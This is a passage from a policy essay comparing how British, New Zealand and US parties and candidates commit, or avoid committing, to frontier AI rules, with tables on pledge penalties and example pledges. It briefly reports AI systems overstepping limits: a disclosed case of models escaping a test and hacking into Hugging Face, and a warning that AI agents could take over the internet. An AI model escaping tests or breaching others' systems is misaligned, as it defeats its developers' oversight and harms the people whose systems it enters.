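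Honest uncertainty explains the early delay better than the recent one. The AI Security Institute has now told Burnham in a letter that it believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute also sees no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more powerful systems, according to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham has responded with much sharper warnings, but he has not said what a British law would require.

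Low public attention to AI has also become a weaker excuse for vagueness. Burnham told the MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July, yet he became clearer only about the danger and diplomacy, not about domestic rules. He may sincerely believe an international agreement would work better, or he may want to avoid a dispute with Washington, and there isn't enough evidence so far to tell which.

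### What have other British parties offered?

The Liberal Democrats took a more precise position on frontier AI than Labour. Their leader, Ed Davey, planned to call for a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI in his September conference speech. He also wanted an international safety agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This would put the party at around 9 on the line, and voters can tell what action it wants and which systems the pause would cover.

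Davey's proposal has some of the same weaknesses as Burnham's. Britain can't create a treaty by itself, and Davey's call, as Nation.Cymru previewed it, included no deadline. Davey also risks less than Burnham, because the Liberal Democrats don't have to maintain relations with Trump and are unlikely to lead the next government. Voters would learn more about the party's position if its MPs had to vote on a domestic version of the proposal, such as Sobel's bill.

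In a 2023 white paper, the Conservative government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as safety and transparency, and ruled out new legislation or a dedicated regulator in the short term. Labour campaigned in 2024 on going further, but it has also relied on existing regulators, so domestic policy on frontier AI remains close to where the Conservatives left it. There is less evidence about the current positions of the Conservatives, Reform UK and the Greens.

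Individual politicians have often been more definite than their parties. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from superintelligence, collected 125 signatures in sixteen months from politicians of several parties. They signed a statement that recognized the risk and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but their signatures don't commit their parties. ControlAI also drafted Sobel's bill. Bills from individual members rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains, so a member risks little by backing one, and that support doesn't show what the party would do.

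### New Zealand's 2026 campaign

In July 2025, New Zealand's governing coalition of the center-right National Party, the libertarian ACT and the populist New Zealand First published an AI strategy that encouraged businesses to adopt the technology and included no regulations. Three months before the election of 7 November 2026, only the Greens had released any campaign policy on AI, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026). The Greens wanted a one-year moratorium on permits for new data centers.

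Replying to The Spinoff, Labour promised an AI policy before the election. It already wanted a law requiring data centers to pay for new renewable power. National told The Spinoff it would have more to say during the campaign. ACT wouldn't confirm or deny that it would publish anything, and New Zealand First didn't respond.

Labour published its AI policy on 9 September. FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) lists more than a dozen commitments, and those on data centers are the firmest. Operators would have to secure their own renewable electricity, pay for their own grid connections and cut their power use when demand peaks. Labour would also ban deepfake pornography made without consent. Its other commitments are worded less firmly, such as to "develop a framework" for copyright, identify gaps in the law and "take steps to understand" the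 cost of AI in the public service.

Labour made two promises that could eventually affect frontier AI. It promised to create an Office of AI inside the prime minister's department to coordinate policy and develop standards, and to align standards with Australia, whose prime minister had announced a similar office in July. Voters could check whether the office opened, but that wouldn't tell them what standards Labour wanted. The policy therefore resembles a procedural promise, although it commits the party to more than hearings.

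David Seymour, ACT's leader and the deputy prime minister, made the most direct remark about loss of control. He recalled learning as an engineering student that by around 2035 intelligence might reproduce itself and do things "adverse to us that we can't control". The Otago Daily Times' *AI enters election campaign arena* reports that he nevertheless thought it unrealistic for New Zealand to influence how the world regulates AI. He suspected the country's "best play" was to be a "fast follower" of debates overseas.

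Following other countries is a reasonable position for a small country, and ACT was honest about how little it intended to do first. But ACT didn't say which countries New Zealand would follow. The European Union has binding rules and Trump opposes robust ones, so New Zealand could end up with almost any level of regulation. Labour's promise to align with Australia was more informative because it named a country.

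The Greens published a fuller policy in October. They would not allow fully automated decisions in public services that could make a substantive difference to someone's life, and they wanted data centers to cover all their own energy use. They offered much less on catastrophic risk. Their co-leader Chlöe Swarbrick said that nothing about the technology was inevitable, including "the claims of existential destruction by tech billionaires", according to the Otago Daily Times' *We don't work for AI*. Her remark shows skepticism about such claims but doesn't explain what the Greens would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

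So New Zealand's parties, like American candidates, made their most easily checked promises about buildings and everyday uses of AI. The Otago Daily Times analysis described the parties' policy development as generally thin. AI was also a minor theme. The Straits Times' *The main parties vying to form New Zealand's next government* (2026), published less than a month before the vote, summarized the platforms of National, Labour, ACT and New Zealand First without mentioning AI. The election result therefore can't show whether any of these AI policies won or lost votes.

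### Coalition, competition or office?

Coalition government doesn't fully explain why parties are vague about AI, though partners who disagree have a reason to leave an issue open. Labour governed Britain alone without legislating on AI, while Germany and Ireland, where coalitions are the norm, backed the Finnish-led call for mandatory testing. New Zealand's coalition parties gave The Spinoff three different answers in August, but New Zealand's Labour Party, which was outside the coalition, hadn't published its AI policy by then.

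Competition among several parties might have the opposite effect, as it does in Aragones and Postlewaite's model once there are enough parties. The Liberal Democrats in Britain and the Greens in New Zealand made definite commitments while larger parties were still vague. But the Greens' early promise was about data centers, and none of New Zealand's main parties tried to win over voters who wanted strict rules on frontier models, perhaps because there were too few such voters to be worth pursuing.

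The Liberal Democrats also fit poorly with the European finding that parties far from the center tend to be clearer, since they usually sit near the middle of British politics. Their distance from power may explain their clarity better than their ideology does.

Labour is the only party here whose position can be compared before and after an election win, and it was more specific about domestic AI law before it won. The best explanation is that it is now in office. A governing party has interests to protect that an opposition party doesn't, such as the AI Security Institute's access to American models. It may also want to avoid committing itself while the technology changes.

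New Zealand seems to show the same pattern, with the opposition making more proposals for regulation than the government. But the opposition was on the left and the government on the right, so ideology could account for the difference. Chueri and Törnberg found that, across their whole sample, party family mattered more than whether a party was in government.

The governments that signed the Finnish-led declaration are the main evidence against the idea that being in government makes parties vague, because they named a specific rule while in power. But signing a declaration is easier than passing a law, and their position in 2026 resembles Labour's in 2024, when it had promised binding rules but hadn't yet had to write them. If those governments pass mandatory testing laws, Britain's delay will look more like a choice that reflects its relationship with Washington. If they also stall, the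 case that being in government is the obstacle will be stronger.

The speeches Chueri and Törnberg analysed could also provide a better test, at least for AI and work. New Zealand changed governments after its October 2023 election and Britain did so in July 2024, so the same parties appear in both government and opposition. The published estimate compares governing and opposition parties in general and doesn't isolate the ones that switched. Following those parties would show whether their speeches changed when they switched. However, AI came up in only about 1% of speeches in 2023, so there are few AI speeches from before New Zealand's change of government.

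## Can a party stay flexible on AI without being vague?

Politicians can argue that leaving their position on frontier AI open serves voters. AI changes within months and a winning candidate serves for years, so a detailed promise may be out of date before it becomes law. Critics reply that voters can't authorize or punish a position a politician never stated, and that donors and lobbyists will settle the open questions instead.

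### How quickly do promises go out of date?

Positions on AI changed quickly in 2026. In *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign complained that his opponent, Mike Rogers, had dismissed concerns about AI in June as "fearmongering". By mid-September Rogers wanted to slow AI down. The measures El-Sayed listed from his own June platform concerned who owns AI companies and which uses of AI to ban, but in October he added a full plan for pausing frontier development.

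The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. House members elected in November will have served less than nine months when those 12 months end.

Congress moves more slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same June draft, had not yet had a hearing.

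Numbers written into a bill can also become outdated. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts a model's original training and any later fine-tuning. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a model that is at the threshold today with a ninth of the computing. A politician whose only promise was to regulate models above 10^26 operations could keep it while leaving equally capable models unregulated.

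Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, argues that "freezing" perfect rules in place won't work. It wants the law to fix one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let licensed testers improve their methods. Fathom developed this approach, so it has a stake in it, but separating the standard from the methods is useful because thresholds and test methods go out of date quickly, whereas a candidate can say now whether the government should have the power to block a dangerous model. Rogers could also have said in June what evidence would change his mind.

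Because AI changes quickly, a party has good reason to leave technical details open, but not to leave everything open. In Kartik and colleagues' model, voters gain by giving politicians discretion, but they still want to limit it when a politician's preferences differ from their own.

### What can voters hold a vague politician to?

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) checked what became of more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. A statement counted as a pledge only if researchers could establish whether the promised action or outcome had happened. "We support" was strong enough if the policy was testable. The test excluded "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families", and it would also exclude a promise of "guardrails" on AI.

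Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges. In the United States, the president's party fulfilled over 60% on average. In an earlier version of the study, Thomson and colleagues put the figure for British governing parties at 86%. Such an average is a weak guide to any single pledge, and Labour has not fulfilled its 2024 promise of binding AI rules. The American party without the presidency also had a relatively high share of its pledges fulfilled, and it usually held a majority in Congress, as Democrats will from January.

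Specific promises are therefore of some use to voters, but the figures don't show that making a promise causes a party to act. Parties may promise mainly what they already intend to do. To show core supporters where they stand, they also make some pledges they can't expect to keep, such as the Republicans' regular promise of a constitutional amendment banning abortion. A Democratic promise to ban superintelligence while Donald Trump can veto the ban may serve the same purpose.

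The evidence is mixed on whether vagueness protects officials from a backlash. Milita, Simas and Ryan ran two survey experiments, one on a national sample and one on a convenience sample, and found that it may not, according to UC Davis' *UCD Political Science alumni featured in The Journal of Politics*. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, concluded from experiments that breaking a vague pledge is safer than breaking a precise one.

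The two findings are closer than they sound. Thomson and Schneider asked American adults to rate a fictional state legislator from their own party, who had made either a clear promise on corporate tax breaks or a vague statement about them. Some respondents also read that economic conditions had changed before the vote. The average ratings, from 0 to 10, were:

| How the legislator voted | After a clear promise | After a vague statement |
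|---|---|---|
| As the respondent wanted | 6.75 | 6.74 |
| Against the respondent's wishes | 4.36 | 4.89 |
| Against their wishes, after conditions changed | 4.81 | 5.31 |

Vagueness reduced the penalty for an unwelcome vote from about 2.4 points to 1.9. Respondents also made some allowance for changed conditions, but they still rated a legislator who had broken a clear promise well below one who kept it. The experiment did not include an opponent reminding voters of the broken promise, as a real one would. When the legislator voted as respondents wanted, mixed messages averaged 6.33, lower than vague ones.

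### Do donors fill the gap?

Campaign groups can ask candidates for more detail than voters get. In February 2026, Public First Action, which favors AI safeguards, sent a questionnaire to candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general. It asked about transparency, national security risks, whistleblowers and the division of power between Washington and the states, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). A candidate could therefore say "guardrails" in public while giving a group with money to spend a much fuller answer.

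It is less certain whether this lets donors decide policy. The group wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic, and published answers would inform voters too. Donors can also lobby politicians who have made clear promises, but those politicians would have to break their promises publicly to give in. Vagueness plausibly makes giving in easier because there is no clear promise to break, though nobody has measured this effect for AI.

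### Three ways to promise flexibly

A party can stay flexible without being vague by making a conditional commitment. The Sanders–Casar bill, for example, would end its pause once a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Voters could observe both conditions, but a president would influence them. A president could lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them with people who would write weak rules.

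El-Sayed's plan gives two different conditions for ending its pause. In one passage, the pause lasts until "real safety rules and enforcement exists", with independent scientists certifying safety. In another, it lasts until guardrails ensure that "all risks to human safety are eliminated", which may never happen. A voter can tell when the pause would begin but not whether it would last two years or indefinitely.

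The event that triggers a promised action matters as much as the action. A death count is easy to check but comes too late. An AI's escape from a test comes earlier, but the developer may be the only one who knows, so the promise works only if reporting is mandatory. El-Sayed wants companies to report such escapes to the government within 24 hours.

Even an imperfect trigger can be useful. Take the earlier example in which the right policy is equally likely to be 3 or 7, and let a politician promise 3 unless a named event occurs, and 7 if it does. A wrong signal puts policy 4 steps off, so if the event gives the wrong signal with probability e, the expected quadratic loss is 16e. This beats a fixed promise of 5, which has an expected loss of 4, if e is below 25%. It beats leaving the choice to a politician who leans 1 step too strict, which has an expected loss of 1, only if e is below about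 6%. Voters should therefore want conditional promises most from politicians they don't trust.

Politicians can also promise to delegate decisions to a named body with stated powers and limits. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent organizations to assess the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary then considers whether to issue an emergency order. Under El-Sayed's plan, danger found in testing would instead trigger action automatically, and his proposed agency would have to publish any exemption.

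Delegation lets officials update the rules without a new law, but it can also move the vagueness from the candidate to the agency. A candidate who promises only "an AI agency" hasn't told voters who would appoint its leaders or what it could order, and they need to know both. Even supporters of a bill may want the government to have broader powers. Fathom, for example, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more tools for acting before a catastrophe is imminent.

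Another option is a law with a fixed review date. The June draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renews the provision. Members would then have to vote on renewal or let the provision lapse, which would give voters a record to judge.

The most important detail is what happens if Congress does nothing, because it moves slowly. Under the draft, states would get their powers back, but a federal testing requirement with the same design would expire, perhaps just as models became more dangerous. For safety rules, a better promise is a compulsory review, with the old rule staying in force until Congress replaces it. Three years is also a long time by Amodei's estimate, so a review date works best alongside an agency that can act sooner.

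### One pledge, written three ways

These invented pledges could all come from a candidate for Congress who is worried about losing control of frontier AI.

| Form | Pledge | What a voter could check |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "I will fight for strong guardrails that keep AI under human control." | Almost nothing, because nearly any vote could fit |
| Rigid | "I will vote to require a federal license for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and against any change to that number." | The votes on licensing and on the threshold |
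| Conditional | "If a developer or federal agency confirms that a frontier model has escaped a test and entered someone else's computers, I will within 30 days sponsor a bill, and vote for any bill, to suspend that model until independent testers certify that the developer has fixed the cause." | The confirmed escape, the date, the sponsor's name, the votes and the condition for lifting the suspension |

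In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI development platform. A member of Congress bound by the conditional pledge would have had to sponsor a suspension bill by late August. The vague pledge would have allowed the member to sponsor the same bill, praise OpenAI's honesty, or not respond. The rigid pledge would have required no response to the escape itself, and it would never cover a smaller model that did the same thing.

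A politician could still evade the conditional pledge by disputing whether a model is "frontier" or by sponsoring a bill with no chance of passing. But any dispute would be over a few words, and because the pledge covers only what one member can do, a presidential veto wouldn't excuse breaking it.

In a close House race in Michigan, the candidates differed in how specific they were about AI. The Democrat, William Lawrence, proposed a moratorium on advanced AI models, independent safety reviews for all new models and liability for harm, according to WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program* (2026). A spokesperson for the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett, responded with "guardrails that protect all individuals" and said Barrett was exploring treaties. Barrett had been specific elsewhere, with bills to ban AI offensive lethal weapons on the battlefield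 and to stop AI from denying medical claims. Those bills restrict particular uses of AI and leave open what he would do about a model that escapes its developer's control.

### How would a voter guide grade them?

The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* suggests five questions for candidates in the 2026 midterms and a color code for their answers. Green means the candidate understands the problem, has actionable solutions and signals that the public interest comes first. Yellow means the candidate is broadly aware of the problem but may not grasp the solutions. Red means the candidate dismisses the problem and may be repeating the industry's arguments. The guide also advises voters to consider which office the candidate is seeking, since a candidate for mayor may know less about federal rules than one for the Senate.

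The vague pledge would probably get yellow and the other two green, which usefully separates "guardrails" from a proposal. But the colors measure agreement as well as clarity, so a candidate who argues precisely against any new AI law would get red, even though voters would know that candidate's position better than the yellow one's. Deadlines and triggers would earn no extra credit, and a single answer can't show whether the candidate said the opposite last month.

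The five questions cover communities' say over AI, regulation in general, jobs, company accountability and children. None is about loss of control, cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a candidate could earn five greens without a position on frontier AI risk. The Center for Humane Technology could have based such a question on its advice to campaigns, *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, which recommends mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A sixth question could be what event would make the candidate support stricter rules, and which ones.

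### Why parties may still refuse

A conditional pledge does political damage as soon as it is announced, even if the condition is never met. Donors who oppose suspensions have a reason to attack it that day, and an opponent's 30-second ad can quote the suspension and leave out the condition. Any benefit comes later, and only from voters who remember the details. If the condition is met, the politician must act at a time they didn't choose, perhaps in a recession or during talks with China. Thomson and Schneider's results suggest that backing out would then lose the politician more support than if they had promised nothing definite.

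Naming the event also means admitting that it could happen. Trump can't easily call the danger a hoax and also say what he would do if an AI escaped human control, and a Republican candidate who says what they would do contradicts him.

Being specific is harder for parties than for individuals because members have to agree on the details. Democrats who agree on "guardrails" would have to settle whether one escape by an AI system is enough to trigger a response, who confirms it, and whether the response is an audit or a shutdown. Leaders may prefer to keep those disagreements private until they have to write a bill. They may also want room to bargain with Trump, whose signature they need, though a public pledge could strengthen their bargaining position by making it politically harder for them to accept less.
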